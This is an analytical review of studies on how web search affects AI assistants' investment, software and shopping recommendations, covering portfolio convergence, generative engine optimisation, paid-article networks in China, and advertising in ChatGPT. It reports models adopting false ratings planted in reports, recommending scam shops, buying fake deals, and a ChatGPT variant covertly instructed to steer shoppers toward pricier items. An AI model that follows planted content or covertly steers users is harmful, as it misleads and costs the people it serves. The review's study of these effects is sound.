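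### Using more facts and still giving similar advice

Search could make the models use more facts about each client and also make the portfolios more alike. Both can be true because feature concentration measures only the relative importance of the facts, not how much they change the advice.

Suppose a hypothetical assistant can recommend only shares and bonds. Without search, it recommends 80% shares to aggressive clients and 20% to conservative clients, and ignores everything else about them. Its feature concentration is 1, the highest possible. The overlap between the two portfolios is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25.

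With search, the assistant takes more facts about each client into account but gives less varied advice. It starts everyone at 50% shares, then adds or subtracts five points each for risk tolerance, age and debt. All three facts now matter equally, so its feature concentration falls to 0.33. But even the two most different clients get 65% and 35% shares, and their overlap is 0.7/1.3 = 0.54.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the client. If the first version told the 62-year-old with debts to hold 80% in shares, the second version's advice is probably better for her. The 35-year-old who can afford to take risks may get worse advice. Ross and Lo's measures cannot distinguish between these cases.

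It is also uncertain whether the model used more facts about the client when it searched. For most asset classes, the surrogates predicted GPT-4o's allocations less well with search. Ross and Lo see this as a sign that the model drew on a broader set of client characteristics. But predictions would also get worse if the advice depended partly on which pages the search happened to return, regardless of the client. Ross and Lo's warning about low R² applies here, because the less accurate a surrogate is, the less its feature concentration reveals about how the model used client characteristics.

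### Explanations can hide the change

A client usually sees one portfolio and one explanation, so she might judge how personal the advice is by how well the explanation describes her. Ross and Lo tested whether search improved the explanations. For 100 clients per model, they asked two other language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the explanation written with search or the one written without it was better.

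The judges compared the explanations on four points: market grounding (citing current rates or economic conditions), specificity (using concrete numbers, named products or facts about the client), profile relevance (fitting the reasoning to the individual) and depth (thoroughness). Each cell in the table shows the percentages of comparisons that the explanation with search won, tied and lost.

| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 |
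|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market grounding | 10 / 90 / 0 | 45 / 55 / 0 | 96 / 5 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Specificity | 19 / 30 / 51 | 85 / 7 / 8 | 63 / 24 / 13 | 72 / 16 / 12 |
| Profile relevance | 17 / 21 / 62 | 87 / 10 / 3 | 45 / 49 / 6 | 37 / 60 / 3 |
| Depth | 23 / 15 / 62 | 86 / 8 / 6 | 85 / 10 / 5 | 83 / 14 / 3 |

(The figures for GPT-5.4 Mini on market grounding add up to 101 because of rounding.)

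With search, GPT-5.4's explanations won 37% of the comparisons on profile relevance, tied 60% and lost 3%, so the judges found them at least as relevant to the client in 97% of cases. But across the whole set of clients, GPT-5.4's portfolios became more alike.

GPT-5.4 Nano shows the contrast even more clearly. For 87% of clients, the judges found its explanations more relevant to the client's profile when it used search, but it also had the largest increase in overlap among the four models. Someone who checked only the explanations would have concluded that search made Nano's advice much more personal.

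A model can give different clients different reasons for the same recommendation. It might tell both a 62-year-old and a 35-year-old to put 20% in money market funds, her because she will soon need income and him because he may want to buy a house. Both explanations refer to real facts about the client. Someone has to change those facts or compare the two portfolios to find out whether the facts affected the percentage.

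The working paper *One Advisor for the Whole World?* found a similar gap between explanations and advice when it gave leading models the same portfolio problem for 21 countries, in each country's own language. The explanations referred to local conditions, but the recommended portfolios were nearly the same everywhere. The recommendations depended more on which model a household consulted than on which country it lived in.

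Unlike the newer models, GPT-4o wrote less personal explanations when it searched. For 62% of clients, its explanation with search was judged less relevant to the client's profile than the one without, even though the overlap between its portfolios did not change. The explanations with search were shorter and more abstract, and one emphasized safety and low risk for a client with an aggressive profile. Ross and Lo suspect that the requirement to search displaced GPT-4o's own reasoning, and that the newer models could combine the search results with knowledge from their training.

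Both judges were language models, and they agreed only moderately. Their average kappa scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.58 depending on the model, where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They may also have favoured explanations that sounded more detailed, but that bias would not weaken the practical point, because human readers may be impressed by the same details.

### Current products or shared news?

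Ross and Lo's experiment gives little support to their suggestion that search anchored the GPT-5.4 models toward "a common set of current products". This is the best-known reading of the study, and it fits the worry that an assistant giving shopping advice might find the same three new phones on every website.

The model had to choose from the same list of products with and without search, so it could not add a fund it had just read about. None of the products was new. Certificates of deposit, S&P 500 index funds and long-term Treasury bonds have all existed for decades.

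The instructions also required the models to look up interest rates, market performance and economic conditions, not products. They did mention investment research as another use of the search tool, so some models may have found articles that praised certain kinds of funds. An article about the best index funds, for example, could have led a model to put more money in index funds in general.

Shared market news is a simpler explanation. Suppose the searches show that savings accounts pay 4% and that share prices have risen sharply over the past year. Each client's model would then have the same evidence in favor of more cash and fewer growth stocks, whether the client is 30 or 70. The portfolios would become more alike even though no page had recommended a product.

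Some of this convergence could reflect good advice. When interest rates rise, human advisers may also recommend more cash to many clients, because the new rate applies to everybody. The convergence would count as anchoring only if the news changed the portfolios more than the clients' circumstances justified. The 35-year-old investing for 30 years, for example, has little reason to change his plans because of one good or bad quarter.

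The surrogate models offer some support for this explanation. Some of the largest changes were in cash, where interest rates matter most. Risk tolerance lost about half of its weight in GPT-4o's cash allocation, and liquid assets gained weight in GPT-5.4's. This evidence is weak because Ross and Lo do not report which products were allocated more or less money when the language models searched.

The instruction may also have changed the advice. A model told to consider economic conditions might build a more cautious, evenly spread portfolio regardless of what the pages contain. The search version did affect the models in ways unrelated to the clients. In the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios, the share of percentages that were multiples of five fell from 89–97% without search to 63–69% with it. GPT-4o's share fell only from 100% to 96%. GPT-4o was also the model whose overlap did not change, so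 a shift in how the newer models worked out their portfolios may have affected both results.

More experiments could separate these explanations. If researchers gave a model without search a fixed summary of the same market news and the overlap rose just as much, the news would be the likely cause. They could also repeat the test after interest rates change, to see whether all the portfolios move in a new direction. To test whether the model anchors on products, they would need a list of real, named funds and searches that return pages promoting some of them.

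### Required search, invented clients and older models

The study describes models that had to search. Ross and Lo also made search optional, and the model they tested searched for 0% of client profiles. It searched for 0.7% when they encouraged it to and 99.9% when they required it to. The paper does not name this model. With optional search, nearly all the clients would have received advice from training knowledge alone, and the convergence could hardly have occurred.

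Other companies' models might behave differently. Ross and Lo tested only OpenAI's models, so that differences in training and search tools would not obscure the effect of a model's capability. In tests by Amani and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to search the web in response to almost six times as many prompts as GPT-5.3-chat. A model that searches that often could expose many more people to any effect of search, and it might also use the results differently.

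The size of the effect is hard to apply to real people because the clients were invented. Age, income and savings were nearly independent in the sample, but they tend to be correlated in real life. A bank whose customers are mostly young professionals would see more overlap in the advice than Ross and Lo did, even if its assistant tailored that advice perfectly, because those customers have similar needs. The experiment also didn't let the models ask questions, which an adviser should do when a client's profile is contradictory.

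Ross and Lo recommend testing realistic clients drawn from the Survey of Consumer Finances, a large survey of American households. *Same Person, Different Advice* has done this with newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one part, the researchers described each of 100 households eleven times, changing only its willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10. Depending on the model, the average recommended share of stocks was 48 to 72 percentage points higher at 10 than at 0. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the households, whatever their age, wealth or time horizon.

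Age still affected the advice given to clients who were more willing to take risks. At a risk rating of 10, the models recommended an average of 85% stocks to people under 40 and 55% to those aged 60 and over. *AI Financial Advice*, a working paper on GPT-5.2, used prompts that a representative sample of people wrote in their own words. It also found that following the model's advice would lead people to hold less stock as they got older, in line with economic theory. Newer models therefore take some account of a client's capacity for risk, though her stated willingness can still outweigh it. *Same Person, Different Advice* did not compare advice with and without search, so it cannot show whether the convergence that Ross and Lo found persists in the newer models.

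## The case that search lets promotion steer advice

The models in Ross and Lo's experiment could recommend only general kinds of investment, such as index funds and savings accounts, so no company stood to gain from the advice. Most people who ask an assistant what to buy want the name of a product, and somebody profits if they buy it. Sellers write many of the web pages about phones, funds and software, and websites that earn a commission on each sale publish others. An assistant that bases its answers on these pages may recommend whatever their owners want to sell.

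Companies get attention on the web in several ways. They can pay for advertisements, which are labelled, or for paid placements, which are articles or reviews that look like ordinary content. They can also use search optimisation, which means writing pages so that search engines rank them highly. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO) when the target is an AI assistant. Companies can also get independent press coverage from journalists and reviewers they don't pay, which marketers call "earned media".

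An assistant has good reason to mention a phone that ten independent reviewers liked. But if the phone's maker paid for ten articles that only look like independent reviews, the assistant is passing on an unlabeled advertisement, and the user sees the same recommendation as if the reviews were real.

### Fifty-two questions from software developers

Techstackups' *What happens when Claude uses web search to pick your stack* describes an April 2026 test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 52 questions of the kind software developers ask when choosing a tool, such as where to host a side project. The model answered each question both without tools and with a search tool. In the search version, the question began with a request to search the web for current information. The model had to rank five products each time, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the names.

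One question was about the easiest way to send a text message when someone signs up. Without search, Claude ranked Twilio first, followed by AWS SNS, Vonage, Plivo and MessageBird. With search, it ranked Zapier first, followed by ClickSend, Text-Em-All, TextMagic and Notifyre.

The two lists do not overlap. Twilio and its rivals sell services that programmers build into their own software, while Techstackups describes the replacements as consumer services and tools that need little code. The model had searched for "easiest SMS API sign up notification", and the top results were lists of easy text-message services on websites that earn commissions.

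Search led the model to write for a different kind of customer, even though the user was the same. Techstackups argues that no engineer would choose the replacements, but the question never mentioned programming, and someone who runs a small shop might well find Zapier easiest.

Another answer contained a clearer mistake. The question asked for a commercial calendar component, a ready-made calendar that developers add to a website. Without search, Claude listed established vendors, including Bryntum, DHTMLX, Syncfusion and DevExtreme. With search, it listed none of these four. The new list included a tool that only picks dates, and free software even though the question had asked for a commercial product. Claude now ranked Mobiscroll first and CalendarKit third. The top search results had included a Mobiscroll demonstration page and CalendarKit's homepage, but none had featured Bryntum.

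Some of the changes were smaller than they looked. When Claude was asked for the simplest way to send about 100 emails a month, search led it to replace Sendinblue with Brevo, but Brevo is the same company, renamed in 2023. Search also led it to add two little-known services, Aha Send and Sender, whose pages target people searching for a simple email service.

Claude could also ignore poor search results. When Claude was asked for the best data grid (a table component) for a trading dashboard, the search returned pages about stock market data and none about data grids. Claude still put AG Grid, an established product, first in both conditions.

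Search improved several answers. When asked what software companies now use to send email, Claude added newer services such as Loops and Customer.io. When asked for the best service for "cold" emails, which go to people the sender has never been in contact with, it named a mix of general and specialist services without search but only specialists with it. Search also helped it find newer tools when asked what was popular with start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. Techstackups attributes the cold-email result to the specialists' own search optimisation, so optimised pages can lead to good advice when the companies behind them sell what the user needs.

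The overall result is harder to interpret than these examples. Across 29 questions about Bryntum's market, Bryntum appeared in 21 answers without search and 18 with it. Techstackups attributes the whole drop to search rankings, but Claude answered each question only once with search and once without. The test therefore didn't measure how much answers vary between runs, and a difference of three could be chance. Those 29 questions also made up more than half of the test.

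Claude could search only once per answer, whereas the median in the logs that Amani and colleagues studied was two queries, and later queries were more specific. A second search might have found Twilio. The article gives no quality score for the full set of 52 answers, so its claim that search hurts more often than it helps depends on its author's judgement. It is evidence about search optimisation, because the pages it describes ranked well in search. It does not cover whether anyone had paid for a mention.

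### How promoted pages could influence an answer

A page can influence an answer only if the assistant finds it, ranks it highly enough to use and accepts its claims. Researchers have studied each of these steps, mostly in separate experiments.

*Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen and Chen, 2025) compared the sources that AI search services and Google use, sorting websites into companies' own pages, social media and earned media. The AI services leaned heavily toward earned media, while Google returned a more balanced mix. The sources also differed among AI services. Amani and colleagues later found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok, so the preference for earned media may not hold for every service.

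This finding concerns press coverage rather than paid promotion. It could be good for users, since reviewers usually have less reason to flatter a product than its maker does. But companies can also use it to decide where to seek attention, and Chen and Chen advise marketers to "dominate earned media". Because a website's independence is hard to judge from outside, an assistant that relies on third-party articles could also rely on one that a company has secretly paid for.

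A recent date can also help a page. Many search systems use a language model as a reranker, which reorders the results of a simpler search. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in this role, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. The models first ranked 100 passages for each of 129 queries. The researchers then added invented publication dates without changing the rest of the text. They dated the lowest-ranked passage 1 January 2025 and went back one year for each passage above it, so the top one appeared to come from 1926.

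When the models reranked the passages, the average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries. The largest shift is about what you would get by replacing the tenth passage with the 58th. One passage moved 95 places. Larger models were usually less sensitive to the dates, but the dates affected every model's rankings.

The average somewhat exaggerates the preference for new pages. The top ten began with the oldest dates, so even a random reshuffling would have made them newer. A second experiment partly avoids this problem by using pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. After a model had chosen one, Fang and colleagues dated its choice 1980 and the other passage 2025. On average, up to 25% of preferences reversed, depending on the model.

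For someone buying a phone, a preference for new pages is often sensible. But many websites change a page's date after a trivial edit, as Fang and colleagues point out, and this would give the page an advantage without adding anything new. Assistants may strengthen the preference through the queries they write. In the Techstackups test, Claude put "2026" in its search for a data grid, although the user had not mentioned a year.

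The last step is whether a model adopts the opinions it reads. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, tested this with 8,868 reports by stock analysts, each of which gave the analyst's rating (bullish, neutral or bearish) in its first sentence. They asked 18 models to read three versions of each report and give their own ratings: the original, one without the first sentence, and one in which that sentence gave a false rating that contradicted the analyst's.

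The main measure was how often the model gave the same rating as the analyst. Agreement was already high without the report's first sentence, which states the rating, because the rest of the report supports the analyst's view. It rose further when the model could read the rating.

| Model | Agreement without the rating | Agreement with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% |
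| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% |

A single sentence had a noticeable effect, even though the reports averaged about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Hu and Zhao report that models also moved toward the false ratings, and that even GPT-5 sometimes followed them. Following a false rating is harder to defend than following a real one, which is at least an expert's opinion. The false ratings contradicted the analysis in the same document.

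Following the analysts did not make the models good at picking stocks. The analysts had rated 72% of the companies bullish and only 0.3% bearish. Hu and Zhao suggest this was partly because of the analysts' overconfidence and their employers' business interests. Hu and Zhao sorted the stocks by their later returns into 30% bullish, 40% neutral and 30% bearish. With the ratings visible, the models were right about 33% of the time, much like the analysts. Answering "neutral" every time would have been right 40% of the time.

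Without seeing the rating, some models did better than the analysts and others did worse. Removing strongly opinionated sentences from the reports improved accuracy by two to four points, especially for small models. An assistant could also remove such sentences from product reviews, though it might lose a reviewer's justified warning.

The experiment gave the reports to the models directly, so it shows how models treat a document after finding it but doesn't test which documents a search would return. Analyst reports are closer to press coverage than to advertising, although analysts' incentives make them less independent than good product reviewers.

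### A network of paid articles in China

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied paid placement on a large scale. They bought two articles about an invented company from a Chinese GEO service, then looked at which other clients the accounts that published them were promoting. They searched for those clients' names to find more accounts, and kept the ones that appeared to coordinate, for example by promoting the same little-known brand within a day of each other.

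By October 2026, Tang and colleagues had identified 466,357 likely placements from 1,985 accounts on three Chinese content platforms. These accounts had very few followers: the median on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, was nine. They conclude that the network depends on search engines and assistants to find its articles.

Of the placements for lesser-known clients, 96% promoted ordinary goods and services, such as bicycles, cat food and skin cream. Health products made up 17% and financial services 14%, areas where bad advice can do more harm. On the main Bilibili accounts, articles that rank or compare products grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search. Half of these articles had a year in the title in 2026, compared with 11% in 2021. If assistants favor recent pages, as the reranking experiment suggests, a year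 in the title may make an article more likely to be used.

The researchers then asked nine assistants for recommendations in nine categories that the network was promoting, usually three times each. They checked the 1,580 different cited pages they could retrieve against three definitions of a page connected to the network. The table gives the share of pages that met each definition for all nine assistants and for three of them.

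| Which pages count | All nine | Wenxin | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a network account | 4.5% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| The above, plus likely copies on other sites | 7.2% | 22% | 0% | 2% |
| The above, plus any page that names the client | 20% | 38% | 16% | 5% |

The last definition includes genuine reviews, so 20% is an upper limit. The first misses copies and accounts the researchers did not find, so 4.5% is probably too low. Wenxin, an assistant from the Chinese search company Baidu, cited the network most. Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, a publishing platform Baidu also owns.

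An assistant can cite a page without recommending the product on it, so Tang and colleagues asked about another 14 clients that had long campaigns and compared each with a leading brand in its category. The assistants named the clients in 52% of 334 answers and the leaders in 68%. The answers came from only 14 questions, and the gap is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for this.

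The paid articles don't account for all of the 52% rate, which seems high for little-known brands. Some of the brands also had independent coverage and would have appeared anyway. The study did not measure how often they appeared with the articles removed. Clients that had published more articles were no more likely to appear, though they probably would have been if the articles had a strong and reliable effect. The result depended mostly on the category. Clients appeared in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, and in at most 17% in four, including cat food.

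In the first set of questions, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning it and in 15% of the others. This difference could arise because the pages influenced the answers, or because a brand that is popular for other reasons appears on more pages and in more answers.

The network had published 1,185 placements naming one client, a bicycle brand, and many of them ranked it as the "king" of bicycle makers above four "queens". Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of three answers and cited an article from the network in one of them. Google's AI Overviews called an established rival the king and attributed the client's claim to commercial promotion. The network had also published articles defending a client that sold stock tips, but 19 of the assistants' 25 answers about whether that client was reliable mentioned a penalty from its regulator.

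The study used older models for some assistants, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for ChatGPT, and reached them through APIs, so its results for ChatGPT may differ from what people see in the app. It also could not test ByteDance's popular assistant Doubao, which blocks access from outside mainland China.

A television programme had already given clearer evidence of cause and effect. Tang and colleagues recount that in March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service that got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. The product had no customers or genuine reviews, and the models could not have learned about it in training, so neither its quality nor its fame can explain the recommendation. The demonstration proves that paid articles can change what assistants recommend, but the frequency of this effect cannot be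 estimated from one product.

### Fake shops in the answers

An assistant can recommend a good product and still send the buyer to a scam shop. The company Podqi tested this by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands: where to buy them, whether they shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports the results, and *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) puts the number of answers at 6,795.

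Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Some impersonated a real retailer or used the name of one that had closed, and others sold imitations. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. If the three assistants gave equal numbers of answers, about one answer in twenty recommended a risky shop.

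Landymore reports that the danger was greatest for smaller brands and that questions about regional websites were among the riskiest. A small brand may have few genuine pages for an assistant to find, and it may have no regional website, so an impostor's site can appear instead. TechSpot reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver similarly found copies of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, in ChatGPT's shopping results. Buyers on such sites pay, receive nothing and have their card details stolen.

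Podqi recorded which shops appeared but not why, so its test cannot show whether search optimisation was responsible. Its questions also asked where to buy a brand, rather than which brand to choose. The stakes are higher when an assistant makes the purchase itself. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test of nine models over 6,156 shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of cases, although Claude Opus never did.

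### Why promotion may matter less

A product can be prominent because it is good. Reviewers who test twenty phones will write more about the best ones, and an assistant that repeats their conclusions passes on useful information. Since AI search tends to favor third-party coverage, it may give manufacturers' own pages less influence than ordinary search does. To show that promotion has distorted a recommendation, researchers need a measure of quality that does not come from the pages the assistant used.

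Zac and Gal used customer ratings for this purpose in an experiment with 265 people, who each had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and kept whatever they did not spend. Those who used ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used ordinary search, but their purchases were not rated higher. The assistants drew attention to established brands, while Amazon's own search favoured best-sellers. However, ratings are a rough guide to quality, and the assistants' focus on famous brands may come from training rather than from the pages they retrieved.

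GEO may also work less well than its sellers promise. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested nine ways of rewriting pages about products, news and other subjects, including making the text simpler or more authoritative. For product advice, a model usually received ten descriptions and had to recommend the best five. The researchers measured how many places a product rose in the answer after they rewrote its description.

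With GPT-4o mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of technique and subject produced a statistically significant gain. The best technique moved retail products up an average of 0.36 places. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no technique produced a significant gain, and most moved retail products down. Gains also shrank as more sellers used the same technique, because one product can move up only if another moves down.

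On the same benchmark, Puerto and colleagues found that the order of the pages mattered much more than their wording. When they moved an unchanged description to the top of the list that GPT-4o mini received, the product rose by an average of 2.77 places for retail goods, 1.89 for video games and 1.60 for books. Companies may therefore be wasting money when they pay for rewriting, but they may still benefit from a higher search ranking. This fits the Techstackups examples, in which highly ranked pages seemed to determine which products Claude named.

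Other researchers have reported larger effects from rewriting. Chen and Chen note that the 2024 paper that introduced GEO found visibility gains of up to 40%. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), Wu, Zhong and colleagues had language models work out which features of a page led to more prominent citations and then rewrite pages accordingly. The pages' visibility scores rose by an average of 36%.

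Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Wu and colleagues measured how much of the answer drew on a page and how early that text appeared. Puerto and colleagues object that a longer mention does not mean the model prefers the product. A model could write a paragraph about a phone and still advise against buying it. Both groups used small or older models in search systems built for the experiment, so neither result shows how well GEO works on current assistants. The benchmark also left out deliberately deceptive techniques, which other researchers have found effective in small tests.

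Another reply is that search companies remove or demote spam, which also protects the assistants that use their results. In the Chinese study, the share of cited pages written by network accounts rounded to zero for four of the nine assistants. But the network publishes on large platforms that search engines trust, and each article looks ordinary on its own. Tang and colleagues recommend that companies look for signs of coordination between accounts, such as copied titles and simultaneous posts about one client, and stop treating articles from the same group as independent evidence.

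Government action has had a limited effect on the network so far. After the March broadcast, China's internet regulator began a campaign against the misuse of AI that also covered malicious GEO. On the main Bilibili accounts, product rankings fell from 50% of placement titles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Other kinds of article replaced them, including some that called rankings misleading and then praised the client. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall after the broadcast.

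### Advertising in ChatGPT

Assistants now also carry labelled advertising. OpenAI introduced it in ChatGPT in February 2026, and the number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. The ads run in 89 countries, and more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear in the Free and Go versions. OpenAI says users can avoid them by paying for a more expensive plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day.

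OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also pledged that the company will not accept money to influence an answer.

ChatGPT uses separate systems to choose advertisements and write answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). To find matching advertisements, the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations of its content. A language model OpenAI trained for the task also interprets the conversation and selects candidate advertisements. An auction then helps determine which one appears (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026).

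This account comes from OpenAI, so outsiders have to take the separation largely on trust. They could test it by repeatedly asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertising, and checking whether advertisers' products appear more often in one group's answers. Individual users are unlikely to notice a bias. Zac and Gal gave some of their shoppers a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products. These shoppers spent over a euro more on average than those who used ordinary search, and did not detect the steering.

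Users may also mistake an advertisement for part of the answer. OpenAI labels advertisements "Sponsored" and puts them on a grey background, which Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* describes as barely distinguishable from the rest. The post notes that Google's advertisements once had a coloured background too, which faded to white over the years.

OpenAI's promise covers only money that companies pay to OpenAI, not money they pay a GEO service to publish favourable articles about their products. If ChatGPT finds one of those articles and recommends the product, the recommendation appears in the answer itself, without a "Sponsored" label.

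## Whether answers really become more alike

The main evidence that search makes recommendations more alike across users comes from Ross and Lo's experiment on investment advice. However, search also led the models to spread each client's money over more products, which can raise the overlap between clients even if a model picks the products at random.

### Overlap from diversification alone

Suppose two clients each hold a random selection from a menu of 20 products, with equal amounts in each. If p is the chance that a client holds any given product, a formula in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, which deals with the same problem in biology, simplifies to:

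expected overlap = p / (2 − p)

If each client holds about 4 of the 20 products, p is 0.2 and the expected overlap is 0.2/1.8 = 0.11. If each holds about 8, p is 0.4 and the expected overlap is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. (With exactly 4 or exactly 8 products, the averages are 0.12 and 0.26.) The overlap more than doubles, although nobody has tailored any of these portfolios. At the extreme, two clients who spread their money evenly over all 20 products have an overlap of 1.

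This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o diversified most but did not converge, while GPT-5.4 converged despite barely diversifying.

The table extends the comparison to all four models. It shows each model's average concentration index as an equivalent number of equal holdings, along with the formula's estimate, based on that number, of how much the overlap would have risen if the models had chosen products at random.

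| Model | Equal holdings, without → with search | Rise expected from random choice | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.3 → 7.7 | +0.09 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.3 → 6.7 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.0 → 6.7 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.9 → 6.3 | +0.01 | +0.07 |

On this rough estimate, diversification could explain all of Mini's increase in overlap and about half of Nano's, but very little of GPT-5.4's. GPT-4o's overlap stayed the same, although random choice would have raised it. The estimate cannot be exact, because it starts from rounded averages and the models did not choose at random. Even without search, their portfolios overlapped by 0.26 to 0.38, compared with 0.14 to 0.17 for random choice.

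Professional investors can also diversify without becoming more alike. According to *The Network of U.S. Mutual Fund Investments* (2018), American funds became more diversified and less similar on average during the global financial crisis. Pairs of funds with heavily overlapping holdings were still far more common than they would have been if funds had invested at random.

### How often repeated answers match

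Even GPT-5.4's increase does not prove that its advice became less tailored, because Ross and Lo report no repeated runs for the same client to serve as a baseline.

For example, suppose GPT-5.4's portfolios had an overlap of 0.60 (an invented figure) when the same client asked twice without search. The measured overlap between different clients was 0.36, so differences between clients would account for the gap of 0.24.

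With search, the overlap between different clients rose from 0.36 to 0.43. If the same-client overlap also rose by 0.07, to 0.67, the gap between the two would still be 0.24, and the portfolios would be more alike only because the model had become more consistent. But if the same-client overlap stayed at 0.60, the gap would shrink to 0.17, and a client's circumstances would make less difference to the advice.

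Researchers have directly measured how much shopping advice varies when the same question is asked again. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) used 50 commercial prompts and two models, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The researchers sent every prompt 30 times within a day, with a web search tool available. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 real shopping questions to the public websites of ChatGPT and Gemini and to Google Search, three times each and usually about two hours apart. The table gives the average overlap between two answers to the same question.

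| System | Overlap between repeated answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (API) | 0.59–0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (API) | 0.50–0.54 |
| Google AI Overviews | 0.42 |
| Gemini (website) | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT (website) | 0.18 |

If two answers each list five products, an overlap of 0.61 means that they share nearly four, and an overlap of 0.18 means that they share only one or two.

Some of the difference between the two studies comes from how they counted. Jack and colleagues counted brands, and only when two language models both classified them as recommended in the answer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted product names as they appeared, so "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" could count as two products, which makes their figures lower limits on how much the answers agree. Two answers that recommend different iPhones also match on brand but not on product. Because of these differences, a baseline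 from one study cannot be used to judge the results of the other.

The wording of a question also has a large effect. When Jack and colleagues made small edits, such as changing "best CRM" to "top CRM" (software for managing customer relationships), the overlap fell to 0.29. Two people who want the same thing may therefore get less similar answers than one person who asks twice. When the researchers added a requirement, such as a country or a type of company, the overlap fell to 0.14. More reasoning effort made almost no difference to the overlap. The researchers work for Unusual, a company with a commercial interest in how AI assistants present brands.

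Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* describes a study that found more agreement between answers to differently worded requests. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai had 600 volunteers run 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. The chance of getting the same list twice was below 1 in 100, and the chance of getting it in the same order was about 1 in 1,000. But some brands appeared in 60% to 90% of the answers to a given kind of request. The volunteers also wrote hundreds of their own requests for headphone recommendations, and most of the answers still included leading brands such as Bose, Sony, Apple and Sennheiser.

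These results are compatible if the leading brands recur while the rest of the list changes. Two lists of five brands that share only Bose and Sony have an overlap of 2/8 = 0.25, which seems low, but both recommend those two companies to buyers. To learn whether search concentrates sales on a few products, researchers therefore need to measure how often each product appears and how often it comes first, as well as the average overlap.

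### The same questions with search on and off

In 2026, Jeff Oxford, the founder of Visibility Labs, ran 1,000 shopping prompts through ChatGPT, ten times each with search and ten times each without. Search Engine Land's *80% of ChatGPT product recommendations change when search is enabled* reports that 19.8% of the products recommended without search also appeared with it. For a typical prompt, that is about 4 of 22 products.

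Ordinary variation between runs cannot explain such a large change. If ChatGPT names a product in all ten answers without search, it would almost certainly name it again in another ten. But only 15.8% of these products appeared at all when search was on. Oxford had expected the most consistent recommendations to be the most likely to still appear with search, but they were the least likely. One possible reason is that a model without search keeps naming a well-known product that a newer version has since replaced.

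With search, the ten answers to a prompt contained 19 different products, down from 21.8 without it. But the average list also shrank, from 6.2 products to 5.2, and shorter lists usually contain fewer different products, so a fair comparison has to allow for their length.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Products per answer | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Recommendations in ten answers | 62 | 52 |
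| Different products in ten answers | 21.8 | 19 |
| Different products per recommendation | 35% | 37% |

The last row would be 10% if all ten answers were identical and 100% if no product appeared twice. It hardly changed with search, since the average product appeared in 2.8 of the ten answers without search and in 2.7 with it.

The percentages slightly favour the shorter lists, because later answers repeat more of the products already named. If ChatGPT had made only 52 recommendations without search, they would have included between 18.3 and 21.8 different products. With search it named 19, which is near the bottom of that range, so search may have narrowed the choice a little. The study gives strong evidence that search changes recommendations, but only weak evidence that it makes them more alike.

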